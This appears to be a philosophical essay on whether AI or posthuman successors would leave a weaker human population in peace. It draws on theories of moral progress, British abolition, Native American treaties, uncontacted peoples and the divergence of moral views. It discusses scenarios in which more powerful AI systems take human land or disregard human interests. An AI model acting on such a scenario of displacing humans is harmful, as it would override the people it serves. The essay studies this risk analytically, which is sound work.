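Peter Singer gave the classic account of reason as the cause of moral progress in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argues that evolution gave humans concern for relatives and for people who return favours. Once humans could argue, they had to justify their conduct to the rest of the group. Since "because it suits me" persuades no one else, they had to give reasons that would apply equally to anyone in the same position. Such reasons also apply to people outside the group. Singer compares reason to an escalator because people who start reasoning may be led further than they intended.

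Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, describes such an inference. A person starts by accepting that the interests of people in their own tribe deserve respect. They then notice that there is no morally relevant difference between members of the tribe and outsiders, and conclude that outsiders' interests deserve respect too. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but logic alone does not establish the second. Someone who thinks that belonging to the tribe is itself morally relevant can reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves.

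Huemer thinks people recognise the truth of that middle step by intuition. He is a moral realist, meaning he believes some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. He thinks liberal values, which he defines as the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to needless violence, are roughly correct. On his view, slavery ended because it was unjust. He argues that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time and that people tend to abolish what they generally consider a serious injustice, so the end of slavery was to be expected.

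Huemer describes a gradual process that requires little of any individual. Most people absorb the errors of their culture, but some are slightly less biased and see a little more of the truth, though not all of it. They campaign for a small reform, and they often win because clear thinkers tend to become writers and leaders. The next generation starts from there. For example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and only after societies had accepted his position could many people see that atheists should be tolerated too.

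His main argument is that the alternative requires a coincidence. The rise of industry might explain the end of slavery, but not why torture, duelling, colonial conquest and the exclusion of women from voting lost support in the same few centuries. All these changes fit one moral outlook. Hopster replies that the changes were connected. Societies influenced each other, adopted similar technologies and economies, and learned from the same disasters. As trade and travel grew, they also needed norms that let strangers cooperate. Later movements also copied the abolitionists' methods and rhetoric.

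Hopster's reply seems enough to explain the apparent coincidence, but it does not show that Huemer is wrong about moral truth. Injustice might be real, and people might sometimes recognise it, even if trade and imitation caused most of the change.

### Safety, protest and experiment

Buchanan and Powell suggest that people develop hostility to outsiders when they grow up with signs that other groups bring violence, disease or competition for scarce food. Where those signs are weak, people can develop a more inclusive morality. Buchanan and Powell compare this with water fleas, some species of which grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. This armour slows a flea down and takes energy to grow, so it is useful only where there are predators. They call inclusive morality a luxury good because it spreads widely and lasts only in societies that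 are fairly rich and secure.

Some of Buchanan and Powell's evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. Buchanan and Powell also point out that racism rises during severe economic slumps and that harsh treatment of foreigners tends to follow outbreaks of deadly disease. Most of this evidence is correlational, and treating trading partners fairly is different from caring about people who have nothing to trade.

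Huemer considers a genetic hypothesis much like this one and objects that aristocrats were the safest and richest people in their societies but were also the oppressors. This is a good objection to the idea that comfort makes people kind, but it is weaker against Buchanan and Powell, who claim only that safety and plenty make an inclusive morality possible, and that literacy, free expression and new moral arguments are also needed.

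Buchanan and Powell's account also explains moral decline, which is harder to explain if reason or truth steadily drives moral change. On their account, believing that outsiders are a threat is enough to cause decline. They describe a manual from Nazi Germany that instructed schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. The children learned a sound moral rule together with a false belief about who was dangerous. Such a belief can also become true, because a group that expects an attack may arm itself, and its neighbours may take the weapons as a sign that it plans to attack them.

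Anderson puts more weight on the people whom an injustice harms, because those who benefit from a practice are badly placed to see what is wrong with it and need others to challenge them. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts her example of John Newton, a deeply religious slave trader who had no scruples about his work. Despite years of private reflection on the Gospels, he came to look back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

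The other part of Anderson's account is practical experiment. After emancipation, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all tried systems of free labour. Former masters and former slaves disagreed about what freedom meant, and in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) Anderson argues that the freed people's resistance to the terms they were offered did much to settle the disagreement. She thinks such experiments correct moral bias best when everyone affected can take part in designing and interpreting them.

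According to Hopster, Philip Kitcher holds that the capacity to follow norms first served to make up for people's failures to respond to one another and to help them cooperate. He thinks the ethical discussion that grew out of this capacity could then go in many directions. If that is right, ethics can improve by better solving problems like these failures of responsiveness and cooperation, without anyone discovering an existing moral truth.

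### The British abolition of slavery

British abolition is a good case for comparing these accounts, because Britain acted against its own interests on a large scale. In 1805–1806, sugar from the British West Indies was worth about 4 per cent of Great Britain's national income, and British ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported over the previous fifteen years. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade reduced Britain's national income by an average of 1.78 per cent a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries' untied aid averaged 0.23 per cent of national product between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly of disease.

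| Loss to Britain | Share of national income, yearly average (%) |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24 |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to planters | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |

These items actually add up to 1.95 per cent. Leaving out the exports to West Africa gives exactly 1.78, so Kaufmann and Pape may have counted them as part of the slave trade. More importantly, most of the total is income that Britain did not earn, and the size of that loss depends on how much of the sugar and slave trades Britain would otherwise have kept. The navy, the diplomats and the courts cost only 0.05 per cent.

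The campaign's results are also open to dispute. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that at its peak the campaign used over 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, far fewer than the roughly two million whom traders carried across the ocean between 1811 and 1850 alone. The trade shrank most when Brazil outlawed it in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, but that figure includes the effect of Brazil's ban, which they say Britain forced it to adopt.

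The idea that Britain gave up slavery because it no longer paid is discredited, according to Kaufmann and Pape. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar islands were already in decline and that abolition served British capitalism. But sugar production reached a new high in 1805, and Britain's share of the world market fell from 55 per cent to 15 per cent by 1850 as rivals kept importing slaves. Britons also knew that abolition could cost them money. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

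Reason, in Singer's sense, probably explains why so many Britons came to think slavery wrong. They believed that all men had a right to liberty, and it was difficult to find a principle that excluded Africans. Yet the view that slavery was wrong was common for decades before anyone organised a campaign against it. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes people who were horrified to learn about the slave trade but did nothing about it.

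Huemer's account explains the worldwide spread of abolition better than its timing. Brown told 80,000 Hours that no lasting and successful campaign against slavery arose anywhere before the British one, even though slavery had existed in many civilisations and slaves had often rebelled. He argues that if abolition had been bound to happen, several independent movements should have appeared. Huemer could answer that moral knowledge builds up slowly and that the first successful movement pre-empted any others. That answer is fair, but it implies that a truth as plain as the wrongness of slavery can go thousands of years without an effective movement behind it.

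The safety account fits the period in some ways. Britain was richer, more secure and more literate than ever before, and Buchanan and Powell describe how abolitionists used these advantages. They printed drawings of conditions on slave ships, supplied clergymen with ready-made sermons, and arranged speaking tours on which freed slaves disproved the claim that Africans could not reason. But Parliament banned the slave trade in the middle of a long war with Napoleon, when Britons had much to fear. Buchanan and Powell could say that the threat came from France and not from Africans, but that would mean general security matters less than whether people fear the group whose treatment is in question.

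Those speaking tours also support Anderson, since the people whom slavery had wronged were changing British minds. The free-labour experiments she cites came too late to explain the ban of 1807. They may help explain why emancipation lasted, though not because free labour proved more profitable. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the British public learned from debates in the 1840s that free labour was less efficient than slave labour, and from 1835 to 1846 consumers paid at least an extra £5 million a year to protect sugar grown without slaves. Parliament then withdrew the protection but did not bring slavery back.

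Kaufmann and Pape's own explanation is less flattering to the abolitionists than any of these. The core of the movement were Protestants outside the Church of England, whose three largest sects made up about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807. They believed God would punish England for several connected evils, including slavery, a corrupt aristocracy and a corrupt established Church. They were never a majority, but several times the main parties were so evenly balanced that one needed their support. Concern for Africans was real, but Kaufmann and Pape doubt it would have been enough without the wish to save England's soul and some luck in Parliament.

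*The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) similarly stresses that Britons signed petitions and refused slave-grown produce partly because they felt they shared the blame for what their country did. This is encouraging for peaceful separation in one way, because successors that felt responsible mainly for their own wrongs might refuse to harm humans without wanting to supervise them. But if Kaufmann and Pape are right, whether successors would make sacrifices to leave humans alone might also depend on the successors' internal politics, which humans would have little power to influence.

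### Whether the trend would continue among successors

Moorhouse and MacAskill give three reasons not to project past moral progress into the future. They ask whether people will agree on the best possible future and work towards it. Successors would need to do much less than that to leave humans in peace, but the three reasons still apply because each is about whether moral progress will continue at all.

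One reason is that modern Westerners learned their values from the same history they are assessing, so it is no surprise that they find it moving towards those values. If Germany had won the Second World War, its heirs might now see moral progress in a history that led to their own, different values.

Huemer replies that whether a belief learned from one's culture is knowledge depends on how the culture arrived at it. Most people believe that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old because they learned it from their culture, and in most cultures in history they would have learned something false. They still know the Earth's age, because people in their culture worked it out by a reliable method. Huemer thinks the reforming process he describes is reliable too, and he points out that liberal values oppose the biases one would expect from evolution and group loyalty, such as the belief that one's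 own people matter more.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that all cultural beliefs are equally suspect. But the comparison with science is weaker than it looks, because geologists can check an estimate against several kinds of radioactive decay, and we have no similar way to check judgments about injustice. Anderson's approach of examining how a change came about is a partial check. Abolition does fairly well on it, since its supporters accepted losses and listened to people who had been slaves.

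If better reasoning or the discovery of moral truth caused past moral progress, then progress should continue among successors, and perhaps accelerate. On Singer's account, reasoning would lead them to extend their moral concern further than humans have extended theirs, and his argument gives no grounds for limiting that concern to their own kind. But greater intelligence might not lead agents with different starting values to agree. Besides intelligence, Huemer's process requires individuals with different biases and a society in which dissenters can win arguments. Posthumans might well have both, but a million copies of one AI system would tend to share the same blind spots, so none would be well placed to notice them.

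Moorhouse and MacAskill's next reason is that the causes of past progress may end. Liberal values may have spread because liberal societies did better economically, or because countries that wanted trade and peace had an incentive to conform. Either cause might disappear if AI systems did all the work and human labour had no economic value. Successors might still treat each other fairly as trading partners, but might not treat humans fairly if humans had nothing to sell.

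Buchanan and Powell's account implies different expectations for posthumans and AI systems. Posthumans who kept human psychology might be generous while they felt safe. But the first of them would be a small minority among billions of ordinary humans, many of them frightened or envious, and moral circles shrink in that kind of setting. An AI system would not have evolved among raiding parties and epidemics, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be kinder when safe or crueller when in danger.

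Their remaining reason is that many groups gained rights by persuading, striking and organising, which cannot help beings who are unable to speak for themselves, such as chickens. Developers might also design digital minds that enjoyed servitude and never complained, even if the servitude was wrong. Humans would be better placed than chickens because they could at least explain to their successors what they wanted, but striking would work only if the successors needed human labour.

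The animal welfare movement is some evidence that moral progress does not always require protest by the victims. Buchanan and Powell find it especially encouraging because the pressure came entirely from outside the group that was suffering. Campaigners used films of slaughterhouses and laboratories, and research on animal pain, to persuade many people that animals' interests count. So far, though, they have changed people's opinions much more than their conduct, and factory farming grew to its present size over the same period.

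## How stronger populations have treated weaker ones

Peaceful separation requires more than sympathy, because the stronger population must leave the weaker one alone on land it could take. Chu claims that all of cosmic and human history makes this the most likely outcome. His examples are the disappearance of other human species (which he admits counts against him), the undefended villages of early farmers, the Spanish conquests and the modern protection of wildlife.

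### Neanderthals and early farmers

According to Chu, *Homo sapiens* wiped out all its close relatives as it spread, except for the great apes, which lived in jungles that humans could not reach. Archaeologists are much less sure that humans wiped out their relatives. The Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, possibly after several thousand years of contact with modern humans. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* groups the proposed causes into demography, environment, competition and interbreeding, which could have acted together. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that nobody has substantiated direct fighting between the two species.

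Climate alone does not explain the Neanderthals' disappearance very well. The area with a climate that suited them was shrinking, but *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* finds that it had been about as small twice before, and they had survived. This time *Homo sapiens* was moving in. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* also found that the last Neanderthals were genetically very alike, which may have made them less able to adapt.

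Interbreeding could have ended the Neanderthals without any hostility. If newcomers supply 1 per cent of the parents in every generation of a small, isolated group, the group's original ancestry falls to 0.99ⁿ of the total after *n* generations. After 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, roughly 2 per cent remains. Ordinary humans could disappear into a posthuman population in the same way, merging with it rather than separating from it.

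So the Neanderthals are weaker evidence of extermination than Chu supposes, but they still give his forecast little support. The two species lived in similar ways, so by Gause's law one was likely to displace the other even if they never fought. The great apes are not reassuring either, because every surviving species is now endangered, largely because loggers, farmers and hunters have reached the forests that once protected them.

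Chu's next example is the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, when many villages seem to have had no defences. He infers that people relieved tensions by moving away, and that war became common only when there was no open land left. But a village without defences was not necessarily peaceful. Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues (2023) reject the idea of a "peaceful Neolithic" in *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe*. They combined studies of 2,363 people and found that about a tenth had skull injuries and roughly 3 per cent had injuries that never healed. At one Spanish site, *Large-scale violence in Late Neolithic Western Europe based on expanded skeletal evidence* found injuries consistent with aggression in 23.1 per cent of 338 people. Accidents may explain some of these injuries, but skeletons also show no trace of wounds that missed the bone.

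Part of Chu's account fits the evidence. In central Europe, massacres cluster towards the end of the first farming culture, shortly before 5000 BC, after centuries in which archaeologists find almost none. We would expect this timing if land shortages led to war, although Fibiger and colleagues also point to growing inequality. *Early Neolithic executions indicated by clustered cranial trauma in the mass grave* reports that killers at Halberstadt in Germany struck a group of outsiders, nearly all of them men, on the back of the head. *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees* describes a case that fits the land shortage explanation less well, because the attackers killed adults and children high in the mountains, where crowding seems an unlikely motive.

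The bigger problem is that people already lived on the farmers' frontier. As the farmers spread from Anatolia, they largely replaced the hunter-gatherers of western and central Europe, according to *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*. However, *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* found that one population on the lower Dnipro, in Ukraine, persisted for 4,000 years, through the transition to the Neolithic. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* found that hunter-gatherers with no farmer ancestry still lived alongside farmers there around 4300 BC. Ancient DNA does not show how much of the replacement came from killing and how much from the farmers' larger families. Either way, emigration may have kept the peace among the farmers by moving them onto other people's hunting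 grounds. Successors who expanded on Earth would also move into places where others already live, though as far as anyone knows, those who expanded into space would not.

### The Americas after 1492

Chu says that exploitation comes from need and weakness. He argues that Spain conquered because it had no dynamic economy at home, whereas rich countries today have no use for more land or forced labour. Britain and Belgium do not fit this pattern. Britain greatly enlarged its empire in the nineteenth century, when it was the leading industrial economy. Belgium was heavily industrialised when its king's agents forced people in the Congo to collect rubber. Growing economies need more raw materials, some of which are on other people's land.

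The conquest of the Americas came with one of the largest population losses in history. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 published estimates and concluded that the population fell by 90 per cent, from about 60.5 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600. Earlier estimates for 1492 range from about 8 million to 112 million. Koch and colleagues included every published figure without judging its quality, so their total is quite uncertain. They describe the fall of 54.5 million as deaths, but it also reflects births that never happened.

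Nobody has established how much of the loss was due to disease and how much to violence. Koch and colleagues regard epidemics as the main cause. Smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases reached people who had no immunity to them, and a new disease commonly killed about 30 per cent of those it reached. Eight such epidemics with no recovery in between would leave about 6 per cent of the population (0.7⁸). But the conquerors made the epidemics worse. War, slavery and forced relocation left people hungry and without anyone to nurse them, so they died of infections they might otherwise have survived. Even so, most of the deaths probably did not depend on anyone intending to kill.

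Weaker populations that survived often had written promises from the stronger ones. The United States ratified some 370 treaties with Native American nations, many of which reserved land for them. The Fort Laramie treaty of 1868 followed a war in which the Lakota forced the army to abandon its forts along a trail through their hunting grounds. It gave the Sioux, who include the Lakota, a large reservation that contained the Black Hills of South Dakota, and it required three quarters of the adult men to sign any later sale of the land. In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the hills, and in 1877 Congress took the hills with the signatures of about a tenth of the men.

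Congress later broke up many reservations into private plots and opened the rest to settlers. Between 1887 and 1934, Native American landholdings fell from 138 million acres to 48 million. The treaties kept some value because courts could still enforce them long afterwards. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux compensation for the Black Hills, but they have refused the money because they want the land. In 2020 the Court ruled that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation in Oklahoma. A treaty might therefore give humans some legal recourse if their successors had courts that were willing to rule against their own side.

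### Peoples who live in isolation

The closest real cases of peaceful separation between unequals are peoples who refuse contact with the states around them. The campaign group Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such peoples or groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. The organisation estimated at least 70 in 2000, but the increase comes from better evidence, not growing numbers. The largest group, the Mashco Piro of Peru, has about 750 members. These peoples know that outsiders exist, and many are descended from people who fled from outsiders.

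North Sentinel, an island the size of Manhattan in India's Andaman archipelago, comes closest to the definition of peaceful separation. A 1956 regulation bans outsiders from entering without permission, and India also closes the surrounding waters, but Indian officials still tried intermittently to make contact from the 1960s until the late 1990s. The Sentinelese sometimes accepted coconuts from them, but regularly fired arrows. India has since watched the island from a distance, under a policy of "eyes on, hands off". In 2018 the Sentinelese killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed to convert them, and India did not try to punish them.

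British colonisers took the land of the ten Great Andamanese tribes, and disease killed most of their people. By 1970 only 19 were left, and the Indian government moved them to a small island to try to save them. They continued to suffer from malnutrition, depression and alcoholism. Survival International thinks the neighbouring Sentinelese probably escaped a similar fate because they attacked everyone who came close.

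Brazil's government, too, spent decades seeking contact with isolated peoples, believing that contact benefited them. More than two thirds of the Matis, whom outsiders first reached in 1975 and 1976, had died by the mid-1990s. In 1987 Brazil became the first country to adopt a policy of no contact, and Peru, Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador have since adopted similar policies. This is an encouraging example of a stronger party learning from the harm it had done, but it learned only after many deaths, some of them caused by officials who meant well.

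On paper, Brazil has also set aside a lot of land. Of its isolated groups, 88 live in forests that the state recognises, at least partly, as Indigenous land. These forests cover 75 million hectares, about 9 per cent of the country, although most of the groups share them with neighbours who have contact with outsiders. The state protected 8,000 hectares for one man, the last survivor of a people whom ranchers and loggers had probably massacred. He lived there alone until he died in 2022. Christiano's argument depends on successors devoting only about a millionth of their resources to weaker beings, and Brazil has set aside a far larger share of its land.

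Protection in practice is much weaker. Another 36 groups in Brazil live on land with no Indigenous status. Full recognition of six territories in Brazil and Peru took between 18 and 41 years. Peru still allows drilling, mining and logging on isolated peoples' land if it judges the work to be in the national interest. According to Survival International, logging threatens nearly 65 per cent of the world's isolated groups and mining more than 40 per cent. Some of the demand for these resources comes from rich countries. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, the French company Eramet mines nickel, a metal used in electric-car batteries, in the forest where about 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa live. Companies from rich countries can still want the resources on this land, even though Chu is right that those countries no longer need to conquer it.

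Survival International warns that almost half of the world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous groups could disappear within ten years. Daniel Aristizabal, the secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, says in Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) that he lacks the information to endorse that figure, but he agrees that the situation has reached a tipping point. Critics quoted in PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* say governments neglect isolated peoples because they do not vote and other people want their land.

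### Wild animals and farm animals

Chu's last example is how people's view of wild animals has changed. Humans once feared lions and now think of wildlife as fragile and precious. He expects that more advanced beings would come to see humans in a similar way.

There is evidence for this change. Governments and communities now protect about 17.6 per cent of the world's land and inland waters, roughly twice the share in 1990, and 8.4 per cent of the sea. In 2022 nearly all countries agreed to aim for 30 per cent of each by 2030. However, most of the protected land was never worth much to farmers. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff compared protected areas in 147 countries in 2009 and found they tended to be higher, steeper and further from roads and cities than other land. Protected status also does not stop all poaching and logging.

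The treatment of farm animals is far worse. Forethought puts the number of land animals slaughtered in factory farms at over 70 billion a year, which may be a little high. United Nations statistics imply that more than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered each year in total, and the Sentience Institute, an American research group, has estimated that about three quarters of farmed land animals live in factory farms. Together these figures give over 60 billion a year, or about seven for every human alive.

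Welfare laws have made life less bad for some farmed animals. For example, the European Union banned barren battery cages for hens in 2012. But such laws regulate the use of animals without ending it. The main federal humane slaughter law in the United States does not cover chickens, which make up the great majority of land animals killed there.

People treat farm animals worse than wild ones because they have a use for them, not because they consider a pig less deserving than a deer. Livestock would therefore be the better comparison if successors had a use for humans, which is the more worrying case. Otherwise the better comparison would be wildlife, and humans might keep whatever land successors did not want. Even wildlife is not really separate from people, since park managers decide how many elephants a reserve can hold and sometimes shoot the rest.

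### Separations between near equals

States have sometimes separated without fighting. In June 1905 the Norwegian parliament declared the country's union with Sweden dissolved, and in August Norwegian men voted for separation by 368,208 to 184. Both countries mobilised troops, but in September their negotiators reached an agreement at Karlstad, under which Norway dismantled some of its border forts and the two sides created a neutral zone. Sweden had a little over twice Norway's population and could probably have won a war, though a bloody one. The great powers wanted peace, and many Swedes saw little point in holding an unwilling partner.

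Czechoslovakia split into two states on 1 January 1993. There were about ten million Czechs and five million Slovaks, and the two governments divided most of the federal property in the same two-to-one ratio. Polls suggested that most people on both sides had wanted to stay together. The politicians who arranged the split did not hold a referendum, but nobody fought to prevent it.

Rough equality helped in both cases, since neither side could easily take what it wanted. But it was not enough in Yugoslavia, which broke up in the same decade as Czechoslovakia. Its republics were also fairly well matched, yet the wars there killed more than 100,000 people. An important difference is that Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks lived intermixed in many areas and disagreed about where the borders should run. Norway and Sweden already had a recognised border, as did the Czech and Slovak republics. The first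 posthumans would have no such border with other humans, because they would live in the same towns and often belong to the same families.

### Why the strong held back

The Sentinelese and the Shompen of Great Nicobar provide an unusually good test of how much the value of land matters, because the same 1956 Indian regulation protects both. North Sentinel has no great commercial value, but Great Nicobar lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and the government plans to build a port, a city and a military base on the Shompen's land. In February 2024, 39 genocide scholars wrote to the Indian government that the project would amount to genocide of the Shompen. Land value surely explains much of the difference in treatment, though perhaps not all of it, because the Shompen are also less hostile to visitors than the Sentinelese.

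An outside protector has sometimes restrained people who wanted land. In 1763 the British Crown reserved the country west of the Appalachian Mountains for its Native American inhabitants and forbade colonists to settle there. Many colonists ignored the ban, and American independence ended it. In 2024 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Ecuador had violated the rights of two isolated peoples by allowing oil extraction and illegal logging on their land. Successors would have no stronger power above them, so humans could hope for protection only from other successors.

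Sympathisers within the stronger group have often been decisive in protecting the weaker one. India planned to settle the Jarawa, another Andaman people, in villages, and abandoned the plan only after a long campaign by Survival International and local groups. But this protection can weaken when sympathisers lose political power. Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, cut funding for protecting Indigenous land and encouraged people to invade it. In 2023, after he had left office, Brazil's Congress passed a law that further weakened Indigenous land rights.

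Resistance works best when the stronger side does not want the land very badly. The Sentinelese keep fishermen and missionaries off North Sentinel Island with arrows, but arrows would not stop the Indian navy. The Lakota won their treaty by fighting, but it did not protect them nine years later, after gold had been found on their land.

### How far the analogy goes

In all the cases of conquest and separation, both sides were human. Successors might lack the drives that made humans dangerous to each other, such as rivalry for mates, and Chu sees no reason for robots to copy those drives. But he also acknowledges that a being that could easily make copies of itself might not fear death, and it would then be harder to deter because nearly all law enforcement relies on that fear.

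An absence of hatred in successors would protect humans less than one might expect. Hatred and contempt contributed to the massacres, but smallpox killed people without either, and a mining company that wants nickel can also do harm without them. Several of the best cases of restraint depended on human sympathy, including that of campaigners who had never met the people they were defending and Brazilian officials who guarded a forest for one man. Successors without such feelings would need another reason for restraint. The historical cases are a better guide to posthumans who kept human feelings, including both sympathy and hatred.

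There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. The European conquests were parts of one expansion, by states that copied each other's methods and carried the same diseases. The no-contact policies of South America are also connected, since Brazil's came first and its neighbours followed. So the 196 isolated groups may provide only two or three independent tests of whether the strong leave the weak alone.

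The sample is also biased. Peoples who disappeared before anyone wrote about them are missing from the record, which makes the past look kinder than it was. But historians may also overlook neighbours who left each other in peace, since there was little to write down. It is hard to say which bias is larger. It is clearer that modern states began to protect isolated peoples and wild land mostly after they had taken nearly everything else they wanted. If successors followed the same course, they might sincerely come to respect human independence, but only once little of it was left.

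## Whether greater intelligence leads to truer moral beliefs

The ethical argument for peaceful separation starts from the premise that successors will hold truer moral beliefs than present humans do. Brazil, for example, stopped seeking contact with isolated peoples only after contact had killed many of them, and more capable beings might recognise such mistakes sooner. The premise concerns only what successors would believe, so it does not establish how they would act.

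### Why better reasoners might be better at ethics

Bostrom made an early case for this premise in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a superintelligence could do ethics better than humans to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. He limited the claim to moral questions that have correct answers and that people can settle by reasoning and weighing evidence.

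Many moral disputes depend on factual questions. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. A better understanding of disease would have corrected Brazil's well-meaning officials without changing their values. Successors would presumably make fewer such mistakes and notice more contradictions among their own principles. But someone who thinks that only their own species matters could know everything about animal pain and still hold that view without contradicting themselves.

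Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests a closer connection between intelligence and ethics. He describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable ability to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. He hypothesizes that this ability and the ability to respond properly to evidence depend on each other as they develop. If so, a highly intelligent AI system might have a deep moral sensitivity that engineers could not easily remove without damaging the system's ability to solve problems. He does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports that some of Railton's evidence comes from psychopaths, who have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones.

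The hypothesis is plausible for children, who learn most of what they know from other people and have to work out whom to trust and what will upset others. Needing to learn from people may explain why an intelligent system would notice their interests, but not why it would treat those interests as reasons to help. A con artist, for example, learns what frightens or flatters people in order to cheat them. The evidence from psychopaths also may not apply to AI systems. In humans, the same parts of the brain may support both sympathy and some kinds of learning, so a fault there would impair both, but an AI system's abilities need not be connected in that way.

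Dung allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers. He doubts only that it would have to care about the answers, and so he rejects the conclusion that it would be moral.

### What moral realism would and would not settle

Moral realists such as Huemer believe in moral truths that do not depend on anyone's opinion, and anti-realists deny that there are any. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 26 per cent anti-realism. If the realists are right, there are moral truths for successors to discover; otherwise, "truer" has to mean something else, such as closer to what a person would believe after ideal reflection, which could differ between people.

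In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares moral truth with mathematics. A human, an AI system and an extraterrestrial will all reach the same result if each proves a theorem correctly. If moral truths are real in the same sense, she thinks there is a decent chance that humans and AI systems will agree about them too. She is not certain they will, because how anyone discovers moral truths is still an open question.

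Mathematicians agree about what follows from a set of axioms, but they cannot choose the axioms by proof alone. If they replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines with a different one, they get another geometry that is just as consistent. Many moral disputes are also about starting points, such as whether animals' interests count. Physicists can measure which geometry fits the space around us. Moral realists need an equivalent way to choose between moral starting points, but they disagree about what it is.

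Forethought's essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill argues that convergence on the correct view of the best possible future is unlikely whichever side is right.

If moral realism is true, the correct moral view does not depend on anyone's preferences, so there is little reason to expect it to resemble what people already want. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it would probably strike most people as very weird, even alien. People who learned it might not care. Or, if believing that an act is wrong always makes people less willing to do it, they might prefer not to learn which acts are wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this may be why people dislike being lectured about giving to charity. Successors that profited from human land would have the same motive not to ask whether they were entitled to it.

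If anti-realism is true, there may be no single moral view for everyone to reach. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another just if you prefer it. People's preferences conflict, if only because each person wants to avoid starving much more than they want strangers to avoid it. A more sophisticated version appeals to what people would prefer after ideal reflection. But someone has to decide how that reflection should work, including how much weight to give first intuitions and simplicity, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far to move from one's present values. Anti-realists can't say that one way of deciding is objectively correct without accepting the kind of standard they reject. And if people decide for themselves, those with different starting points have no particular reason to reach the same view.

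Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with two people whose views have largely converged. Both accept classical utilitarianism, which says that the best future is the one with the most pleasure after subtracting pain. They still need to agree on what pleasure is and which brains or machines produce it most efficiently. Even then, they may disagree about which experiences are best. One might prefer unchanging serenity and the other the excitement of discovery. If each thinks the other's favourite is worth a hundredth as much as their own for the same energy, a future designed entirely by one would achieve only 1 per cent of what the other thought possible. Splitting the energy equally would give each of them 50.5 per cent.

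More intelligence might not help two agents who disagree about which experiences are better, because they could already agree on every fact about how the experiences work. A moral realist can say that at least one of them is wrong. But if moral anti-realism is true, nothing about the experiences themselves shows which is better.

The example is convincing about the best possible future, but successors could leave humans in peace without such precise agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that very different views can share their most urgent priorities, such as curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, even if they diverge later. The two hedonists would also agree that torture is bad. It is less clear that they would agree to leave humans the energy that falls on Earth, since each could use it to produce more of their favourite experience.

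### Reflection as a walk from a common starting point

Humans agree on many moral questions, but some of this agreement is due to pressure, which makes it weaker evidence that further thought would settle the rest. In 1890, while the United States government was pressing the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the church's president reported a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Posthumans or AI systems would have less reason to conform to human opinion if humans could not put pressure on them.

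Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that because people have done so little moral reflection, their present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more of it. Two people who start in the same place and each walk 10 metres will still be near each other. If they keep going for 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will take them far apart.

In a simple model of how moral views could drift apart, two people begin with the same views, and each period of reflection moves each of them one step in a random direction. After *n* periods, the typical distance between them is √(2*n*) steps, or about 14 steps after 100 periods and 141 after 10,000. The gap keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

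The result changes if something pulls both people towards the same view. Suppose that before each random step they both move 1 per cent of the way towards the same point. If they start together, the typical gap between them levels off at about 10 steps, or √(2/(1 − 0.99²)). Any initial difference also shrinks, and the pull removes more than 99 per cent of it within 500 periods. Whether reflection drives people apart therefore depends on whether such a pull exists, which the random-walk model cannot establish.

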